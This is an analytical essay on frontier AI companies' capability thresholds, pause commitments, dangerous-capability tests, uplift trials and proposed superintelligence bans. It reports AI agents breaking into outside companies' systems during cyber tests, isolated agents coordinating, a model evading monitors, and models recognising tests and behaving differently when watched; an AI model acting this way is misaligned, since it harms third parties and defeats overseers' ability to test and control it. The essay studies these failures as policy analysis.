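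A model reaches the level OpenAI calls High if it could give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who is trying to make a known biological or chemical weapon. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for a model released in September, describes one of the company's biology tests. It has 156 questions about why laboratory procedures failed, which scientists wrote from procedures they had used themselves. Twelve experts with doctorates also took the test. OpenAI treats their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold, and Astra scored 48%.

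The table compares how the three companies handle roughly the same danger.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Meaningfully helps people with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon | Significantly helps people with, say, a science degree make and use one that could do catastrophic damage | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
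| Evidence | Test scores with indicative thresholds, and expert judgement | An argument from all the evidence, with no fixed tests | "Alert thresholds" based on tests, expert assessments and other sources |
| Response | No release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Filters on the model's inputs and outputs, restricted access, protection against theft | A written argument that release is safe, and stronger security |

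Google measures uplift, the extra help a model gives to someone attempting harm, against a world without generative AI. But when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider what other public models can do. If a competitor's equally capable model has weak safeguards, Google can reason that releasing its own adds little risk. This is a fair point about the effect of one release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

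### Which levels require a halt?

OpenAI comes closest to setting a capability level that stops development. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, reaching the High level blocks only a model's release. At the next level, Critical, the company must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. It is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

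None of Google's levels requires a halt by itself. A model that reaches one needs adequate security before development continues, and safeguards before external release. For the levels that concern automated AI research or a model that might undermine human control, Google also requires safeguards before risky uses inside the company. But it says further development doesn't have to wait for these deployment safeguards.

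Anthropic used to have the clearest commitment to pause. Under its original 2023 policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company's safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation.

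The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to do the latter unilaterally. It admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

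It still promises to delay development in two situations, and both concern models that could automate AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

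This leaves out the situation that most worries people who want a pause, where a careless competitor is close behind. A model that could help make biological weapons wouldn't trigger either promise. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but every company already had that freedom.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments". Anthropic still reasonably argues that a lone pause may create new dangers, and may prevent little of the loss if somebody else builds the same model a few months later. However, its promise to delay now depends on facts about competitors as well as on the model. Anthropic could delay one of two identical models but not the other because a rival was six months behind in one case and six weeks behind in the other, and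 it might not know how far behind the rival was.

### When nobody can rule it out

A single medical test is rarely good at both ruling out a disease and confirming it. Ruling it out requires a sensitive test, which rarely misses people who have the disease, while confirming it requires a specific test, which rarely gives a positive result for people who don't.

AI companies' early tests were mostly of the first kind. A model that couldn't answer basic questions about laboratory work was unlikely to guide anyone through making a weapon, so an inexpensive quiz was enough to clear it. Passing the quiz didn't show that a model was dangerous. Suppose that 99% of dangerous models pass such a quiz and that a tenth of all models are dangerous. The next table uses these invented figures to show what happens as harmless models improve.

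| Harmless models that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Likelihood ratio of a fail | Share of all models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9 | 0.01 | 19% |
| 60% | 1.7 | 0.03 | 64% |
| 95% | 1.04 | 0.2 | 95% |

In the bottom row, a fail is still reassuring, but hardly any model fails, and a pass is almost uninformative. If a company has to show that a model is below the threshold, and its test can no longer show that for any model, the company flags the model by default. This is what companies mean when they write that they "cannot rule out" a capability, so the phrase reflects the limits of their tests as much as what the model can do.

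In October 2024 Anthropic took on that burden of proof by replacing tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds. Seven months later it released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it was using for the first time. Anthropic had concluded, partly from trials of how much the model helped people, that it could no longer clearly rule out the possibility that Opus 4 could significantly help someone with basic training make a weapon. It had ruled this out for every earlier model, and it hadn't established that Opus 4 could give such help. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, didn't need the protections, so the procedure still led to different protections for two new models.

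OpenAI used the same reasoning in July 2025 when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology. It called this a precaution, since it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. By September it had retired two of the tests it used for that rating because its models had become too good at them, and it was considering retiring the laboratory quiz too.

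Raising the flag by default was probably right in these cases. A false positive meant that some biologists got refusals to legitimate questions and that the company spent more on security. Both are minor compared with the feared harm. This argument would be much weaker if a flag meant stopping work for years.

Models still fall below the thresholds on tests for the highest capability levels. Astra fell short on all four tests that OpenAI now uses for Critical capability in biology, which involve predicting the results of unpublished or specialised experiments. On one, predicting how well variants of a harmless virus shell assemble, it scored 0.53 against an indicative threshold of 0.60. On another, predicting whether certain viruses can enter the cells of various mammals, its best version scored 0.45 against 0.75. These results are reassuring only if a dangerous model would have reached the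 thresholds, which nobody has been able to check. For three of the four tests, OpenAI chose the threshold partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it admits the choice was difficult.

Anthropic has had the same problem with its threshold for AI research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold.

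### Astra

OpenAI's assessment of Astra went from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding in under a month, which makes it the fullest public example of a company applying a capability threshold. OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal.

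On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring for risky actions whenever the model was used as an agent.

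The extra evidence came in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026). Astra had a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI didn't rely on that score because the model might have seen some of the flaws during training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did far better on it than its predecessor. The company also had experts try the model on a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

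This demonstration is rule-in evidence with a very high likelihood ratio for such abilities, because a weak model might guess its way through a quiz but can't break into a browser by luck. Deciding whether the first condition was met still took judgement, since it requires "many" critical systems and OpenAI's two main examples were one browser and one operating system.

In the same post, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, and it released the model two days later. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the added safeguards included stronger training to refuse harmful requests and monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later.

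#### What the threshold caused

The threshold wasn't the only reason OpenAI slowed down that summer. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra wasn't involved. The company's best-known pause, two weeks without certain reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), followed that incident. On 1 September, OpenAI said that the incident had prompted the pause and that the purpose was to harden its training systems. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had named both the incident and the early findings about Astra as reasons for slowing down.

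| What OpenAI did | Hugging Face incident | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped research runs in which leading models could run code or use internet tools | Yes | No |
| Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Yes | Perhaps a contributing reason |
| Held back its largest planned training run until 28 August | Yes | Probably a contributing reason |
| Paused work with Astra that didn't meet the new security rules | Laid the groundwork | Yes |
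| Monitored every use of Astra with tools, including ordinary internal use | Laid the groundwork | Yes |
| Delayed parts of Astra's development and release | In part | Yes |

The system card supports this division. OpenAI first introduced strict controls because of the incident, and "soon after" strengthened them because of Astra. The two-week pause is therefore weak evidence that capability thresholds can stop training, since it resulted mostly from an accident.

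The accident also exposed a gap in the thresholds. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, so whichever model broke into Hugging Face had a lower rating. For models rated High, OpenAI's main restriction is on release, but the break-in happened during testing. In August the company announced that it would revise the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

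### Is a threshold that ends in release a pause criterion?

A capability threshold is arguably a rule for choosing safeguards rather than a criterion for pausing AI. OpenAI confirmed the most serious rating it has ever given a model and declared the model fit for release on the same day. On this view, a threshold delays a launch by a few weeks but can't stop a company from building increasingly capable models, which is what most people who want a pause are worried about. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported a similar case in September, when Google kept Gemini 4 Argon from the general public "for now" and released it to a limited group.

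The other answer is that stopping until safeguards are ready is a sensible way to pause. Biologists did the same when they held off on recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and few people would deny that they paused. OpenAI did stop some of its work on Astra. This kind of threshold is also a better answer than a fixed date to Aaronson's question about when a pause should end, because it ties the end to something that reduces the danger.

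The second answer seems right about the form of the rule, but it makes the decision depend less on the evidence that triggers the pause and more on the evidence that ends it, which is much thinner in Astra's case. OpenAI had to show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it judged for itself whether they did. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, the model refused 91.5% of requests. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting through within eight tries. The real chance should be lower, because attempts aren't independent and there are further filters and account checks besides the model's own refusals. Astra could also sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors in tests where the company told it to try. None of this proves that the release was a mistake, but OpenAI's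 standard contains no number from which an outsider could work out what result would have kept Astra back.

OpenAI has a much stricter rule for activity inside the company. When its monitoring system raises a top-priority alert about a model's behaviour, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Here, being unable to rule out a problem is enough to require a stop. OpenAI can accept this because a false alarm interrupts only one run.

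### Thresholds without numbers

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found conditions for halting development in eight of them, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That count probably predates Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, and a condition for halting can be very vague.

OpenAI's current framework has six capability levels, Anthropic's has four and Google's has seven. Only two of these 17 have a number in their main definition, and both concern AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's is the more detailed. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling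 means fitting two years' progress into one. If training compute and efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, the doubled rate would be 81-fold (9 × 9) a year.

Even this definition needed two revisions within five months. In July Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but something else, such as a shortage of chips, slowed it down by as much. Its reason was that the overall trend might then continue. Google's nearest equivalent also requires progress to accelerate from historical rates. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, although AI was automating some parts of the work. Such a threshold is easier to check than a prediction, but a company might not cross it until the acceleration has begun.

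Koessler and colleagues suggest limits based on harm instead, such as a maximum increase, in percentage points, in the likelihood that cybercriminals use a model to do a given amount of damage. Such a limit accounts for how many people would misuse the model and how well the safeguards work, and it lets a company treat biological and digital dangers consistently.

A simple calculation shows what this would add. Let *n* be the number of groups that would attempt a certain kind of attack each year, *u* the amount by which the model raises each group's chance of success, and *g* the share of that help which the safeguards block. The expected number of extra attacks per year is

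$$R = n \times u \times (1-g).$$

Suppose that 200 groups would attempt an attack each year and that the model adds 0.1 percentage points to each one's chance of success. Without safeguards, there would be 0.2 extra attacks per year, or one every five years. If society will accept no more than one extra attack in 1,000 years, the safeguards have to block at least 99.5% of the model's help. A capability threshold is roughly a limit on *u*. OpenAI's decision to release Astra depended at least as much on *g*. Outsiders can check the claim "sufficiently minimized" only if the company states its limit on *R*.

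Nobody knows these quantities well. If the estimates of *n* and *u* could each be ten times too high or too low, the safeguards might need to block anywhere from 50% to 99.995% of the help. A company that wanted to release its model could pick convenient values and present the result as precise. Because of this uncertainty, Koessler and colleagues would still rely mainly on capability thresholds. They also think regulators should decide how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic concedes in its own policy that third parties should ultimately judge whether every leading developer's argument for safety is good enough.

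## Do dangerous-capability tests predict harm or only general ability?

AI companies rely heavily on test scores to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. But new models usually beat their predecessors on almost every kind of test. If a model's score on bioweapons knowledge rises whenever it gets better at mathematics and programming, the test may be measuring general ability rather than danger. A danger test is worth running only if it predicts what people can do with a model's help, or what the model will do unprompted, better than an ordinary exam would.

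### Danger scores rise with everything else

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) made the first large comparison between safety tests and general ability. It combined 12 ordinary benchmarks into a general ability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely results on various safety tests followed that score. One was WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers.

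| WMDP subject | Correlation with general ability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

We would expect roughly these figures if WMDP were one more general exam. The general score accounted for 71% of the variation in the ordinary benchmarks, so a typical benchmark's correlation with that score was about √0.71, or 0.84. The last column shows that using such a quiz as a second test after a compute threshold would mostly repeat the first test.

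The models in that comparison are long out of date. They also ranged from half a billion to well over a hundred billion parameters, and a range that wide makes high correlations easy to get. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own data, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. Its more recent analysis of 17 benchmarks found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so what a benchmark is supposed to measure affects the correlation surprisingly little. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive.

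Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for why models' scores on different tests rise together. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything at once, or they may have many separate abilities that rise together because developers pay to improve all of them. If the first explanation is right, an ordinary exam would give adequate warning of dangerous abilities. If the second is right, a model could be excellent overall and still lack a particular dangerous skill, and only a specific test would reveal that. Anthropic's Claude models have tended to be better at working as agents than their general scores predict, and worse at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI sees this as slight evidence for the second explanation.

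A danger test can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with general ability. If ability is what makes models dangerous, scores on any valid danger test must rise with it, which is how Ren and colleagues interpreted the WMDP results. The correlation shows only that WMDP adds little to a general exam, not whether both measure danger or neither does.

Scores on tests of how models behave are less closely correlated with general ability. In the 2024 comparison, more capable models tended to be slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), with correlations between −0.28 and −0.43. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models are inclined to use dangerous abilities, found that this inclination was only weakly related to general capability. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models tested, had one of the worst scores. But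 *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents avoid unsafe steps in long computer tasks, found that models that were better at following instructions tended to be safer. It excluded tasks that the agents failed to carry out, so the result covers only agents competent enough to finish.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested 12 commercial models, released over 41 months, on chemical and biological hazards. They scored each model's knowledge, its resistance to a persistent attempt to extract harmful help, and the usability of any harmful help it provided. Knowledge rose in all four model families. Resistance changed in different directions in different families, and the harmful help that models provided didn't become less usable. Correlations between the three measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, which suggests that a knowledge test can't replace the other two.

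With only 12 models, though, a correlation of 0.33 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.8. Such estimates are unstable. Wang and colleagues compared scores on R-Judge, the benchmark for spotting unsafe agents, with scores on a test of misaligned behaviour. After adjusting for capability, they estimated the relationship at 0.41 with 18 models and 0.23 with 25.

### What people can do with a model's help

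An uplift trial is a more direct check. Researchers give some people an AI model and others only ordinary resources, then compare how well the two groups do.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also did better than experts on three of the four sets of tasks that experts had attempted. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't using the models' full capabilities.

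The largest laboratory trial had a very different result. The research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety filters off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without a teacher on five tasks that represented the steps of making a virus. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

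The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). If the normal rate is 6.6%, that interval runs from AI cutting it to 1.6% to AI raising it to 17%. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it.

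So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. It would therefore have found no significant effect 64% of the time if AI doubled those odds, and about 95% of the time if AI had no effect. This gives the null result a likelihood ratio of 0.64/0.95, or about 0.67, so it lowers the odds that AI had this effect rather than none by only a third. The result is stronger evidence against a tripling, with a ratio of about 0.28.

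The trial can't show whether Anthropic's flag on Claude Opus 4 was a false positive. Participants could use Opus 4, which Anthropic had put under stronger protections a month earlier because it couldn't rule out serious help with weapons. But they could also use the Gemini 2.5 series, and according to Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the Pro model had reached none of the company's critical capability levels. Because participants were free to switch between models, the trial can't show whether Opus 4 helped more than the others. Its confidence interval also includes both no help and a great deal.

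A later analysis suggests that the null result may not last. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. On one core task, the original analysis had recorded 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that poor laboratory skill was the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that just 29 had ended up with a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29). Those 29 may have been the more careful participants, in which case 41% is too high for everyone else. Many participants had followed bad advice from the models on a step that needs no laboratory skill, and the models of 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

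Even a large uplift in a trial does not necessarily lead to an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

### When an expert-level answer isn't uplift

Amazon's trial is unusual because it allows a danger criterion to be compared with a measured outcome. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how 527 non-experts wrote attack plans for fictional scenarios, with or without an unreleased model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had been written with the model. One criterion was whether the model gave expert-level instruction in at least a tenth of the cases. Another,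 "material uplift", required a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the grading scale, both in plans written from scratch and in plans that people revised with the model's help.

| Type of weapon | Share rated expert-level | Flagged as expert-level | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | Yes | No |
| Biological | 19% | Yes | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes | Yes |
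| Nuclear | 26% | Yes | No |

The expert-level criterion flagged all four cases, but only the radiological one showed material uplift, so the criterion's likelihood ratio for predicting it is 1. Setting the cut-off at 50% would clear the biological and nuclear cases, but no cut-off can flag the radiological case without also flagging the chemical one, which scored higher. The comparison covers only four cases and one model, and material uplift is a strict standard that may have missed smaller effects. The outcome is also only experts' opinion of written plans that nobody carried out. After Amazon added safeguards against the radiological risk, it retested the model, which no longer exceeded the thresholds.

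Later trials haven't superseded the one at Active Site. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that the AI company Reflection ran before releasing its model Beam. Novices had five hours to plan how to make a dangerous virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its result wasn't statistically significant. Because it compared Beam with another AI model, even a large trial of this design could find no difference when both models are dangerous.

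Companies settle for quicker tests partly because large trials are slow. A researcher on the Active Site trial wrote for METR (2026) that it cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year, during which companies released four new leading models. The researcher proposes running a large trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests are still informative.

### Why novices can't clear a model for experts

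The same researcher warns that the trial addressed only one threat, a novice who uses AI to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. A trained biologist with bad intentions can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions, and already has the practical skills that novices lack.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that success requires both a correct plan and the skill to carry it out, and that AI raises the chance of a correct plan from 20% to 60%. Novices who can carry out a correct plan 10% of the time would go from 2% success to 6%, a difference that a trial with 75 people in each group would probably not detect. People who can carry it out 90% of the time would go from 18% to 54%. An expert might need less help with the plan, but even one whose plans are already right 80% of the time could gain up to 18 percentage points, compared with the novice's 4. But there are far fewer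 experts than novices, and an expert who needs no help gains nothing. We can't tell from the trial which group's gains would matter more overall, because it included no experts.

Test designers should therefore start with a particular attacker and identify what is stopping them. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) recommend measuring the abilities that are bottlenecks for that attacker. In their main example, software developers might want to sabotage the power station or similar facility where they work. They can already program, so a model's general programming skill matters little, but they may lack the ability to move through a network without setting off alarms. A test of that ability would be less likely to flag every capable model, though it might still do so if the same training improves both skills.

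### Able and inclined

Uplift trials concern people who misuse a model, but in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company without being asked to. The agents were rated below Critical, so the rating did not predict which of OpenAI's models would cause a serious incident first.

OpenAI then built a new test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the break-in. It added security infrastructure around the task as bait, which a model could attack instead of solving the problem. The company compared Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It ran the first of the two tests in the table without the safeguards it uses in its products.

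| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity rating | Below Critical | Critical |
| Went for forbidden targets | 56% of runs | No runs |
| Refused when testers tried to trick it into helping with hacking | 59% | 91.5% |

The rating makes Astra the more dangerous model, while both behavioural tests make it the safer one. The results don't contradict each other, because an AI model does unauthorised damage only if it tries, succeeds and gets past the safeguards:

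$$P(\text{damage}) = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{succeeds if it tries}) \times P(\text{safeguards fail}).$$

A capability threshold measures the middle term, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose Sol, which tries in 56% of cases, succeeds in a tenth of those. It would then do damage in 5.6% of cases where nothing stops it. A model that always succeeds but tries in only 1% of cases would do damage in 1%. Apart from the 56%, these numbers are invented, and a more capable model might do far more damage each time. The third term, the chance that nothing stops the attempt, also matters. Later tests led OpenAI to believe that its product safeguards at the time would have prevented the break-in.

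Misuse works similarly, except that the intention comes from the user. Attempts to trick Sol succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 8.5% for Astra. If refusals were the only safeguard, Astra's help would have to be about 4.8 times as useful to an attacker as Sol's before Astra added more risk. It might be, given that Astra can break into a well-defended browser.

Low capability is still reassuring, because a model that can't hack won't break into anything even if it is inclined to. High capability is much harder to interpret without a measure of inclination. But inclination can change quickly. OpenAI trained Astra to respect restrictions after earlier models had ignored them, and somebody who steals or fine-tunes a model may be able to undo such training while leaving the ability intact.

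Astra's clean record also doesn't mean it will never try. If a model makes no attempts in 100 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, a company running 1,200 agents would see about 36 attempts.

### Incidents without a denominator

Several other companies had similar accidents that summer. Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems, according to CNN and The Indian Express. As real outcomes, these incidents are more valuable than most test scores, but using them to calculate how often the companies' danger ratings are right requires caution.

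We can't measure how well dangerous-capability tests predict harm, even roughly. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Because the agents influenced each other, that could count as 700 failures or one. We also don't know how many other models had the same opportunity and didn't take it. Without that number we can't calculate specificity, just as we couldn't from Hansen and Tickner's list of alleged false alarms, which left out technologies that had never alarmed anyone.

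Companies also find more incidents where they look harder. Suppose flagged and unflagged models cause equally many incidents, but a company notices 90% of those caused by flagged models and 30% of the others. The flagged models will then seem three times as dangerous, and the rating will seem to predict harm when it doesn't. A company's disclosures may distort the picture further. All these break-ins also happened during tests in which developers had asked the models to practise hacking, so they may not tell us much about ordinary use.

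The Hugging Face break-in does refute one claim, that a model below the top threshold is safe to test without strong containment.

### Models that recognise a test

A danger test also assumes that a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Suppose a model would attack a forbidden target in 10% of real situations but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, testers will see attacks in only 1% of runs on average, and they have a 37% chance of seeing none in 100 runs. A clean result would then cut the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of less than three. If such a model never recognised tests, it would almost certainly attack at least once in 100 runs, so a clean result would be very strong evidence that the model was not dangerous in this way.

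The UK AI Security Institute ran into this problem when it investigated a July 2026 incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during one of the institute's tests. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less when the institute replayed the scenario, but remarked more often that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved or just better at recognizing tests. Either could also explain Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's bait test.

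Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's four incidents, the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A model that thinks nothing is at stake may attack targets it would otherwise leave alone, so a test can overestimate a danger as well as hide it. The UK institute found little sign of this in its own case. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

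If models get better at recognising tests as their general ability rises, knowledge quizzes will flag more and more harmless models, while tests of inclination will miss more of the dangerous ones.

In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's risk report, which had claimed that, as of July, the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misaligned behaviour. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

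METR also wasn't confident that the methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If they wouldn't, a finding of low risk is about as likely when the risk is higher as when it is low, so it is little evidence that the risk is low. Most of the reassurance then has to come from the models' limited capabilities, which Anthropic and its competitors are working to extend.

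## Would proposed bans on superintelligence cover today's AI?

AI companies write their own capability thresholds and judge whether their models have crossed them. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), Congress would set the criterion instead, and some violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced the bill on 23 September 2026. Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

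The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and any system with one of six "precursor" traits. It would also pause work on AI systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is staffed and has set rules. The pause alone would stop development of the leading companies' largest models, so the effect of the two bans depends largely on what they would prohibit beyond it.

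### Matching people or beating them

The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September defined superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, and any system that people could easily modify to do so. The bill that followed three weeks later set a higher threshold, defining superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

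That change could decide whether the definition covers today's AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI released Astra on the day the sponsors announced the bill, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that does about as well as people at most intellectual work. If Astra is AGI, it met the summary's definition, but it meets the later one only if it beats people at most tasks. GPT-4 might have met the summary's definition in 2023, when it did about as well as people on many professional and school exams. It has since gone out of date without causing a catastrophe.

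The stricter wording still leaves the reader to choose which people to compare AI with, and on which tasks. Frontier models beat the average adult at far more tasks than they beat a leading specialist at. The result also depends on how the reader divides tasks into domains. Someone who counts algebra, geometry and statistics separately but treats all office work as one domain will find more domains where AI wins.

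A system also counts as superintelligent if it could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity. This test is close to the orangutan criterion. It would probably not cover any AI model now in use, but nobody can estimate how many dangerous systems it would miss.

A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, lists both long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance, according to Congress Docket, a website that summarises legislation. If a system must have both to be covered, a chatbot that only answers questions is exempt, however clever it is. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a British bill also seeks to ban superintelligent AI. Whether it covers current models will depend on which people it compares them with, and on which tasks.

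The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy isn't troubled by unclear boundaries, according to Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition for the bill. He argues that laws routinely regulate categories that experts have to interpret, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. The bill provides for a board of expert advisers. Relying on experts works well for medicines, where a company can ask the regulator first and a borderline case leads to more paperwork. It is harder to defend where a wrong guess is a crime, and the bill's criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

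### The precursor traits

The bill proposed by Sanders and Casar would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of six precursor characteristics, which it defines as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November, named two of them, accelerating AI research and hacking. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds weapons design, deception and self-modification. The sixth may be resisting shutdown, since *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sanders's office, says the ban would cover systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands".

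The verdicts in the table are the author's own.

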